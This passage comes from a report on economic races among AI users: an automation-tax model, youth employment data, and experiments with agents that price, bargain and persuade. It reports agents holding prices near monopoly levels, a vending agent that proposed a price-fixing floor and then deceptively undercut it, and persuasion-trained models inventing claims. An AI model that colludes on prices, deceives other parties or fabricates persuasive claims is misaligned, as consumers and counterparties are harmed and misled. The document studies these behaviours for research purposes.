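A basic income goes to everyone, with or without a job, so it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether the firm automates or not. It makes people better off but gives no firm a reason to keep a worker. It can also worsen the problem, because higher profits attract more firms, and each then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates either. A firm that keeps 75 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible, so it automates the same 56 tasks.

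Profit shares do slightly better because workers spend part of the money on the firms' products, but that spending, too, is divided among ten firms. Even if workers received all the profits, each firm would still automate 46 tasks. No owner would share profits voluntarily, since each euro given away brings back only 8 cents in sales.

A firm can earn more by staying out of a voluntary agreement to limit automation. If five firms join, they earn 16.8 each, while the five that don't join earn 18.7 each. If all ten agree to stop at 20 tasks, a firm that breaks the agreement gains 6.5. Firms also can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, although AI agents that negotiate and verify agreements might change that. Punishing a firm that breaks the agreement would also be hard, because a firm that has paid to automate won't readily reverse it.

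Retraining reduces the harm itself. If workers recover three quarters of their income instead of half, ℓ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the gap shrinks from 36 tasks to 18. Firms automate slightly more, but the amount of automation that suits them best also rises.

The tax works by charging each firm for the sales that its rivals lose:

τ = ℓ · (1 − 1/N) = 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36.

A firm that automates a task now saves 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 and still loses 0.04 of its own sales, so it stops at 20 tasks. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that people should pay for the harm they cause others.

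How much owners gain from the tax depends on where the revenue goes. Each firm pays 7.2 in tax. If the government keeps the money, each firm is left with 14.8, less than the 15.5 it earns without the tax. If the government returns the same amount to every firm regardless of how much it has automated, each firm has the full 22. If the money goes to the displaced workers and they spend four fifths of it on the product, each firm ends up with about 20.6. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the revenue on these workers and their retraining, which would also allow the tax to fall over time.

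Tax inspectors would have to count automated tasks, which is harder than measuring profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, audits and records of AI purchases. They also warn that the tax might drive automation abroad if only one country introduced it.

### Where the lost spending goes

The right tax depends on how much spending is lost. Suppose workers who lose their jobs soon find others that pay as well, so ℓ is zero. Each firm would then do best to automate 60 tasks, but a tax of 0.36 would hold it to 24. Even if it got the revenue back, it would earn 6.5 less than without the tax. If ℓ were 0.4, the same tax would raise its earnings by that amount.

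One objection is that when wages fall and profits rise, owners have more to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners already have all the everyday goods they want and will buy luxuries or financial assets instead. A firm that makes everyday goods can't quickly switch to luxuries, because its factories, brand and staff suit its present business. Even if owners spent 30 per cent of their profits in the same sector, each firm in the example would still automate 55 tasks. This reply explains why mass-market firms might lose sales, but not why firms as a whole would, since the sellers of luxuries gain.

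New jobs could also replace the lost income. In the model, firms automate too much if displaced workers recover less than their old income and too little if they recover more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rely on 1993 research that found large and lasting earnings losses among displaced workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. Early figures may therefore make AI look worse than it will turn out to be.

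However, counting only the people who lose their jobs can understate the loss. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers cost 70 per cent of a human wage and compete with people for vacancies. Of the people dismissed, 94 per cent found work again at some point. Yet unemployment was 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI, partly because AI workers filled vacancies that would otherwise have gone to people. About 12 fewer people had jobs when firms could dismiss staff, and about 5 fewer had jobs even when the simulation ruled out dismissals.

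Falling wages could also slow the race to automate, since they make workers cheaper relative to AI. If wages in the example fell by 30 per cent, each firm would automate only 27 tasks, but the number that would be best for the firms would drop to 2. The gap closes only when wages get close to the cost of AI, and by then workers are poor even if they have jobs.

Interest rates are the most serious difficulty for the theory. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so a shift from wages to profits increases saving and lowers interest rates, which encourages firms and households to borrow and spend. If rates fall far enough, total spending recovers. Some firms still lose customers, but others gain them, and the usual argument for a corrective tax no longer applies.

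Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy without frictions. They argue that the loss is real if interest rates are near zero and can't fall further, or if displaced workers can't borrow to get through the transition. The first condition held in the United States from 2009 to 2015, for example, but it is not permanent. Their model covers a single period and has no interest rate, so it can't test this defence.

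They also mention an early sign of strain: business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to American growth in the first quarter of 2026. That would fit a loss of consumer demand, but it also follows from the interest-rate argument, in which other spending replaces consumption.

### A different reason for too much automation

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). In their model, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe it, automation harms workers who can't borrow while they move to new jobs. For example, a worker may need to retrain for a year before she can earn as much as she used to. If she can't get a loan to spread the cost over the rest of her career, she has to cut her spending sharply for that year, and the firm that replaced her ignores that hardship.

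In Beraja and Zorzi's model, firms can automate too much even if there is only one firm. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the problem disappears under monopoly because it arises from each firm ignoring the sales that its rivals lose when it automates. Beraja and Zorzi would slow automation to protect workers, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would slow it even if only profits mattered. Giving displaced workers access to credit would remove the cause of the problem in Beraja and Zorzi's model. It might also help with the problem in *The AI Layoff Trap*, since workers' inability to borrow is one of the two conditions under which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect displaced workers to spend less.

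### Employment up to 2026

The lost spending matters only if many people lose income. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025, according to a count cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, and attributed about 55,000 of them, roughly one in twenty, to AI. An employer's stated reason may not be the real one, so payroll records are better evidence.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll firm ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6 per cent, while employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to language models rose by about 4 per cent. They find no sign of economy-wide job losses.

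Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. This is closer to the simulation without dismissals than to the layoffs in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

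The effect on total spending must be small so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the exposed occupations. An 11 per cent fall in jobs for that exposed group is less than 0.7 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Employment among older workers has grown.

AI may not be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap shrinks to 9 points when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education might explain the difference, or AI might have more effect on occupations with more graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books. The exposed occupations had also started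 to diverge from the others before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

Other data partly support this. *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link employers and employees. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates. Both findings can be true if graduates who miss out on exposed jobs take other work. They would then lose the difference in pay between the two jobs rather than the whole wage.

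The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work alone, however, their gap narrows only from 18 to 15 points. The two results measure different things, since the bank's concerns unemployment among graduates and theirs concerns the number of young people in particular occupations.

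Firms that buy the most AI don't seem to be shrinking. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study by Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. The study covered more than 21,000 American firms. At those that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption. Fast-growing firms may simply buy more AI, and some of their growth may have come from taking business from rivals. Still, the figure doesn't fit the simple idea that each firm that adopts AI replaces its staff.

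Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced people over the next two years, though more strongly for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to hire fewer beginners but more experienced people. In an experiment within the survey, managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a new employee when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context. This supports the assumption in *The AI Layoff Trap* that each further task is harder to automate.

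None of these figures can show whether the race is happening, because firms would cut jobs to save money even without it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors, such as customer support. They add that job losses are not yet large enough for this pattern to be visible.

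## Experiments with AI agents that trade and bargain

Job losses and falling profits have many causes, so it is hard to tell from economic data whether competition among users of AI agents has left them collectively worse off. In an experiment, researchers can rerun the same market with a different AI model, instruction or rule and see what changes. Several teams have done this with language-model agents that set prices, ran shops, bid for work and haggled over second-hand goods. Prices rose well above the competitive level in some of these markets and fell in others.

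### Two sellers that keep prices high

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models compete in the simulated market that Calvano and his co-authors had used to study Q-learning. Each model set one firm's price in each of 300 periods. It was given both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer, and it couldn't send messages. Because no memory carried over between periods, each model wrote notes on its plans and insights, which were given back to it in the next period.

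The main experiment used GPT-4 and two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation. The "profit version" added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "sales version" added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the profit version. It brought the two firms almost as much profit as a monopolist would have earned, and in some runs prices went above the monopoly level.

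Both agents benefited their firms at the buyers' expense. Under the demand formula, raising the price from the competitive level of about 1.47 to the monopoly level of about 1.92 increases the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per period and reduces consumer surplus by about 39.

The sales version of the instructions gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit version whether a lower price would sell more, the agents consistently said yes. Yet the reminder in the sales version was enough to lower prices. Such instructions are difficult to regulate because few people would find it suspicious to tell an agent to protect profits.

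Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes to find out why they avoided low prices. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then went back to an earlier period of a run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting, the agent set lower prices.

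The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and this response faded over several periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that a similar pattern in Q-learning programs is not necessarily a punishment strategy. Replacing the notes provided stronger evidence, because it showed that concern about price wars can itself raise prices.

At one price change a minute, 300 periods take five hours, whereas the Q-learning programs would have needed years. The results also held when Fish and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the much newer GPT-5.2, made demand unequal or gave the two firms different pricing algorithms.

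*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which uses the model DeepSeek-R1, finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. An agent that cares only about today's profit will undercut its rival, however patient the rival is. This is consistent with Fish and colleagues' result, since two different algorithms may be about equally patient.

More capable sellers may also be better at avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how profitable it would be. Better agents harm the owners who use them in the café game, but in a market like this one they could benefit the owners and harm the customers.

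### A cartel that lasted until the first price cut

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version of Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. In the Arena version, several agents run rival machines and can talk to each other.

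*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. According to Reece (2026), who summarises a TechCrunch report, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

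The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64. If all customers went to the cheapest machine, Sol would sell three times as much and earn almost three times the profit, until the others responded. The same incentive drives prices down to cost in the Bertrand paradox. Sol misled its rivals, but the price cut served its own principal and saved customers one cent a bottle.

Agreeing on a minimum price is open price-fixing, which competition law generally forbids when people do it. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment made no agreement, yet their high prices lasted longer. Sol broke the deal but didn't finish first. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, although purchasing and many other decisions also affect that figure.

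Coordination sometimes raised prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier test in which agents were told to maximise profits. Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its rivals, and bottled water rose to $3. Price wars also broke out in the Arena. These episodes show that language models can form cartels and break them, but not how often they do either.

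### Bidders that push wages down

*Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simulated freelance platform where all the freelancers are AI agents. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Clients can't see how skilled an agent is, only its price and a reputation based on its past work. In the test comparing different models, eight language models and two simple rule-following programs competed for 16 jobs a round. Each could take three jobs at once, for a total of 30, so almost half of their capacity was bound to stay idle.

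In its simplest form, the platform's formula for ranking bids is

score = qʷ / (p/b)¹⁻ʷ,

where q is the agent's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, p is its bid, b is the client's budget and w is the weight on reputation. Suppose one agent has a reputation of 0.9 and another has 0.6. If w is 0.5, the second agent has to bid a third less than the first to draw level. If w is 0.2, about 10 per cent less is enough. When clients care mostly about price, a good reputation is therefore worth little, and so is the training that helps an agent earn one.

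The agents bid lower when clients cared more about price, and trained more when clients cared more about reputation. Chiu and colleagues found that clients did worse at both extremes of price sensitivity. If clients were very sensitive to price, the agents' average skill fell, and if clients hardly cared about price, wages rose.

Wages also depended on whether the platform published the winning bids. When agents could see them, they undercut each other aggressively, and wages fell lower than with sealed bids. In one round, an agent reasoned that undercutting by 0.10 dollars hadn't been enough last time, so it would now try 3.30. Agents also trained less when bids were public. Chiu and colleagues cite a 2016 study of human freelancers that likewise found fiercer price competition and lower wages with open bidding.

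The agents' owners are in a race to the bottom, since each has to lower its bids to keep winning jobs and all end up with lower pay. Clients gain what the owners lose, as in the cafés' price war, but clients may lose some of that gain later if the agents stop improving.

### Why public prices had opposite effects

Both of Fish and colleagues' agents could see every price, and their prices stayed high. When Chiu and colleagues' agents could see the winning bids, their prices fell. The markets differ in several other ways:

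| | Sellers | What agents know or can send | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fish and colleagues** | 2 | Both firms' past prices, no messages | Above the competitive level, in some runs above the monopoly level |
| **Vending machines in 2026** | 3 | Emails to rivals | Agreed minimum price, which one seller soon undercut |
| **Chiu and colleagues, open bids** | Several | Winning bids and reputations | Fell as agents undercut each other |
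| **Chiu and colleagues, sealed bids** | Several | Winners and reputations | Higher than with open bids |

With only two sellers, public prices let each notice a price cut quickly and respond, so a cut gains little. When many bidders have idle capacity, a published winning bid shows the losers what they have to beat, and if one bidder holds back, another takes the job. This fits the theory that collusion is harder with more firms, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the instructions and products also differed.

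How far ahead the agents look may matter just as much. Fish and colleagues told their agents to maximise long-run profit. An agent in Chiu and colleagues' study reasoned that the game could end in any round, so it was better to earn money now than to train. The same reasoning would favour undercutting a rival today over keeping both sellers' prices high.

The safest conclusions come from comparisons within a single experiment. Fish and colleagues changed a few lines of the instructions, and Chiu and colleagues changed what bidders could see. Prices shifted in both experiments, although the models stayed the same.

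### What a stronger agent is worth

When two agents bargain over the price of a single item, each dollar the seller gains costs the buyer a dollar. A better agent can therefore help the person or firm it represents just by making the other side worse off.

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of 100 dollars. An AI model interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging platform, and nobody could step in once trading began.

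The company ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every participant had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus market counted, and the participants didn't learn which market it was until they had filled in a survey. That market produced 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

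Participants completed about two more deals when their agent was Opus than when it was Haiku. Among 44 items that sold once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. For example, it sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 from the same buyer. In a broader estimate that used all 782 deals from the four markets and also accounted for the buyer's model, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the price.

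The two advantages nearly cancel when both sides have the stronger model. By those estimates, an item that sells for 20 dollars when both have Haiku would sell for these prices:

| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller has Haiku** | 20.00 | 17.55 |
| **Seller has Opus** | 22.68 | 20.23 |

If using Opus cost each side $1 more per deal, the seller and the buyer would each still gain by switching to it, whatever the other did. But if both switched, the seller would keep $19.23 instead of $20, and the buyer would spend $21.23 instead of $20, including the extra dollar for Opus. The choice of model would then be a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice of whether to buy an agent for a contest.

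The extra deals could still make the stronger model worthwhile for everyone if they wouldn't have happened otherwise, but some may have come at other participants' expense. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199, so there is no sign that more Opus agents meant more trade. With only four markets, this is weak evidence.

Participants with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is even-handed, compared with 4.05 for Opus's deals. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A race to buy better agents may therefore depend more on published comparisons or advertising than on users' own experience.

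Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were a self-selected group and that the market wasn't especially competitive. People trading with colleagues may also bargain less hard than strangers would, and some participants told their agents to be nice. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate how well Opus haggles if it was better at finding promising deals.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between strong and weak agents in a simulation. Nine language models negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves over cars, electronic devices and real estate. Both agents in a negotiation knew the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its own budget. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree on a price.

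When both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers got a discount of about 6 per cent on the retail price. Replacing the seller's agent with one of three weaker models reduced the seller's revenue by 7 to 14 per cent, while replacing the buyer's agent raised the buyer's cost by only 1 to 2 per cent. The seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than its revenue, because its costs stay the same. If a product costs the seller 80 and normally sells for 100, a price cut of 14 per cent reduces the profit from 20 to 6.

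These figures come from 39 negotiations that all the pairings completed. The average price was about 1.4 million dollars, so the figures mostly reflect the most expensive properties. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger versions of the same model got better deals, both as buyers and as sellers.

In Project Deal, by contrast, a strong agent was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers. The results may differ because the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' simulation knew the retail price, which gave even a weak agent a reference point, whereas some items in Project Deal, such as a broken bike, had no retail price.

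### Instructions that helped and instructions that did not

Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to bargain aggressively, and others wanted them to be friendly. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more for their items, but they had told the interviewer that they wanted about $26 more. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect on sale price.

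Agents earned more when Chiu and colleagues prompted them to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. They earned $634 on average, compared with $537 and $419 for agents that used the same model, GPT-5, with two common general-purpose prompts. Further tests suggested that self-assessment helped most, while the instruction to plan added little, perhaps because the model already planned without it.

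The instructions in Project Deal changed an agent's manner, while Chiu and colleagues' instructions changed what it considered before choosing a job and a price. Because the number of jobs was limited, part of the better prompt's benefit came from taking jobs that rivals would otherwise have won. If every owner used that prompt, each would probably gain less from it, much as in the table of Haiku and Opus prices.

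### When an agent's mistake starts a race

The high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment and the low wages in Chiu and colleagues' came from agents that pursued their principals' interests, but other harmful results came from agents that did their job badly.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants certain dishes from a restaurant with certain amenities, such as outdoor seating, or a similar combination of services from a contractor. The customer's agent has to find the cheapest business that meets all the requirements. A correct order is worth twice the average price of the items, and an order that misses any requirement is worth nothing. If the average price is 20, a correct order at 18 gains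 the customer 22, while a wrong one at the same price loses 18.

When given a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still did better than a simple rule of picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking its amenities.

All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. That figure is the ratio of first offers accepted to third offers accepted, and doesn't measure how much better a late offer would have to be to win. The ratio was lower in some cases, such as when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the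 third 13 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could gain more from answering faster than from improving what they sell. Businesses would then be in a contest over speed, because only one can answer first no matter how much they all spend. The simulation didn't test this prediction, since its businesses couldn't learn or invest.

Such a race would be easier to stop than the one between the cafés, because a customer whose agent waits for several offers gets a better deal even if nobody else's agent waits. If enough customers made the change, speed would lose its value. By contrast, a café owner who switches to an agent that recommends early closing loses money.

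Longer lists of options also made the agents' choices worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. The theory that AI agents will lower prices relies on them comparing every offer, and in Varian's model a buyer whose agent accepts the first offer is still a captive buyer.

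In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, bargaining agents made errors that would cost their users money. Buyers' agents based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for the models that did so least often. Sellers' agents based on the same model accepted prices below cost in about 8 per cent of cases. Some buyers' agents revealed a large budget when the seller's agent asked, and then agreed to pay more than the listed price. In these cases, the seller's agent benefited its user by exploiting the other agent's mistake.

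Agents also bargained less hard when they had more money to spend. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budgets that produced the largest and smallest discounts. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only accept a discounted offer. But agents with ample budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, even though they were told to get the lowest price possible.

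Project Deal had a cheaper example. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

### Rules tested in simulated markets

Sealed bids kept wages higher on Chiu and colleagues' platform, so clients paid more. Agents trained more when they received performance pay instead of a flat fee, and clients gained more from the market over time. For a job worth 10, an agent with a flat fee earns 10 however well it does the work. An agent with performance pay earns 6 if the quality of its work is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 if training raises the quality to 0.8.

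Another rule might speed up the fall in wages by letting clients verify the quality of an agent's work perfectly and at no cost. Clients would no longer need to rely on the agent's reputation, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that agents might then compete on price alone. They haven't tested this, and it seems less likely where better work is worth more to clients, since they could pay for verified quality.

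Limiting how many jobs an agent can do at once may prevent a few agents from dominating the market. In simulations with simpler programs, Chiu and colleagues found that agents with a high reputation captured more of the market when each agent could do more jobs at once. A greater variety of jobs partly offset this, because agents could specialise. Platforms for human freelancers have such a limit without a rule, because people can't copy themselves to take on more clients.

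Agents can coordinate without communicating, which is a problem for rules against collusion. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, language models decided how much of several products to make, and divided the products among themselves without exchanging messages. A ban on messages might have stopped the vending machine agents' price agreement, but it wouldn't have prevented this division or the high prices in Fish and colleagues' market. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on Lin and colleagues' experiment and applies publicly posted rules to a simulated market.

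A platform may itself take part in the coordination. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents. Consumers lose even though nobody has made an agreement. Better shopping agents would remove some of these biases but would do nothing about sellers that have learned to avoid price wars.

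## Experiments with AI agents that compete for audiences and shared resources

A seller can win customers with a lower price or a more flattering description. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to persuade audiences and measured how often the trained models misled those audiences. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander in which the god Moloch stands for competition that people can't leave even though nobody wants it. Other researchers have had agents compete for limited shared resources, such as a charging point or the fish in a lake.

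### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

In training, a model writes two versions of each text. Twenty simulated readers, each GPT-4o-mini with a different short biography, comment on both and choose one. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers train the model further on the version most readers chose and discard the other. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the readers' comments, which can teach it what they liked in a pitch. Neither method rewards or penalises accuracy.

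El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for several kinds of harm. These are the results for text feedback:

| | Choices won against the untrained model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | Misleading pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% |
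| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | Misleading pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | Unsupported numbers | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | Unsupported numbers | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | Unsupported numbers | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | Unsupported numbers | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches also became more common, rising from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

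El and Zou counted a text as "disinformation" if GPT-4o found figures in it that were missing from its source. This test would count a correct figure from the model's training data but miss a lie that contained no number. In one example that counted, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. For sales pitches, GPT-4o applied a broader test based on American consumer law. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 88.

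Some of the headline percentages look larger than the changes behind them. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of Llama's pitches, or about three more per thousand. The share of the untrained model's pitches that GPT-4o judged deceptive varied by more than that over three runs, from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent. The abstract also pairs the 14 per cent rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales that came from the other training method, and its election figures come from two different models. Qwen's social media posts provide much stronger evidence, because the share with unsupported numbers almost tripled and hardly varied between runs.

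Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, but it did not always accompany success. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misleading pitches by 57 per cent but barely changed its sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer unsupported numbers. Some of the harm may therefore come from the extra training itself rather than from learning that deception wins. Training a model on versions picked at random would help separate the two causes, but El and Zou report no such comparison.

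### Simulated readers and real buyers

The simulated readers included fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again beat the untrained ones. Misleading pitches again became more common, by 18 per cent on average, as did populist language, by 19 per cent. But the frequency of unsupported numbers in speeches did not change on average, and in social media posts it rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method. The finding about disinformation therefore depends heavily on who the simulated readers are.

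El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices. That is 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent among simulated customers. The similarity suggests that simulated customers can predict which pitch will persuade people, at least for this model and task, but it doesn't show that the false claims made the descriptions more persuasive.

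The participants also couldn't find out later that a case wasn't silicone. Real customers can return a product or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge may punish invented claims. That check weakens if AI agents do the buying. The real customer is then a language model too, so a language model that plays a customer is no longer a stand-in.

For the sellers, one comparison in the sales task looks much like the café race. Llama trained with either of the two methods won about 56 per cent of choices against its untrained version. When the two trained versions competed with each other, the version trained with text feedback won only 50.5 per cent. Most of the advantage disappears once the rival trains too, but customers still face pitches that are, if anything, slightly more misleading. Total sales couldn't rise in this test because every reader had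 to choose one of two pitches. In a real market, better pitches might also attract new customers.

A company that supplies models can restrain all its customers at once, which no single seller can do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks. Anyone who uses open models can avoid such checks.

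### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Agents that compete for a limited resource can harm one another without misleading anybody, by crowding the resource until it is worth little to any of them. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that decide in each round whether to request a resource. If the number of requests does not exceed the capacity C, the agents that made them gain a point and the rest lose one. If requests exceed C, the resource overloads and the scores are reversed.

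Most of the agents use small language models. A model sees how many agents made requests in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. A separate program adds up the probabilities of all digits from 0 to C, which gives the forecast chance f that there will be room. The agent then makes a request with probability

p · f + (1 − p) · (1 − f),

where p is its disposition. An agent with a p of 1 follows the forecast, and one with a p of 0 does the opposite. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

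| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| **1** | Make requests at random with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents |
| **2** | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to their scores |
| **3** | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
| **4** | Different models, with dispositions that adapt to their scores |
| **5** | As in level 4, but agents also form groups with similar dispositions |

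When C was less than about half of N, level 1 overloaded the resource least often and level 2 most often. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, while one with five stations should invest in different models that learn.

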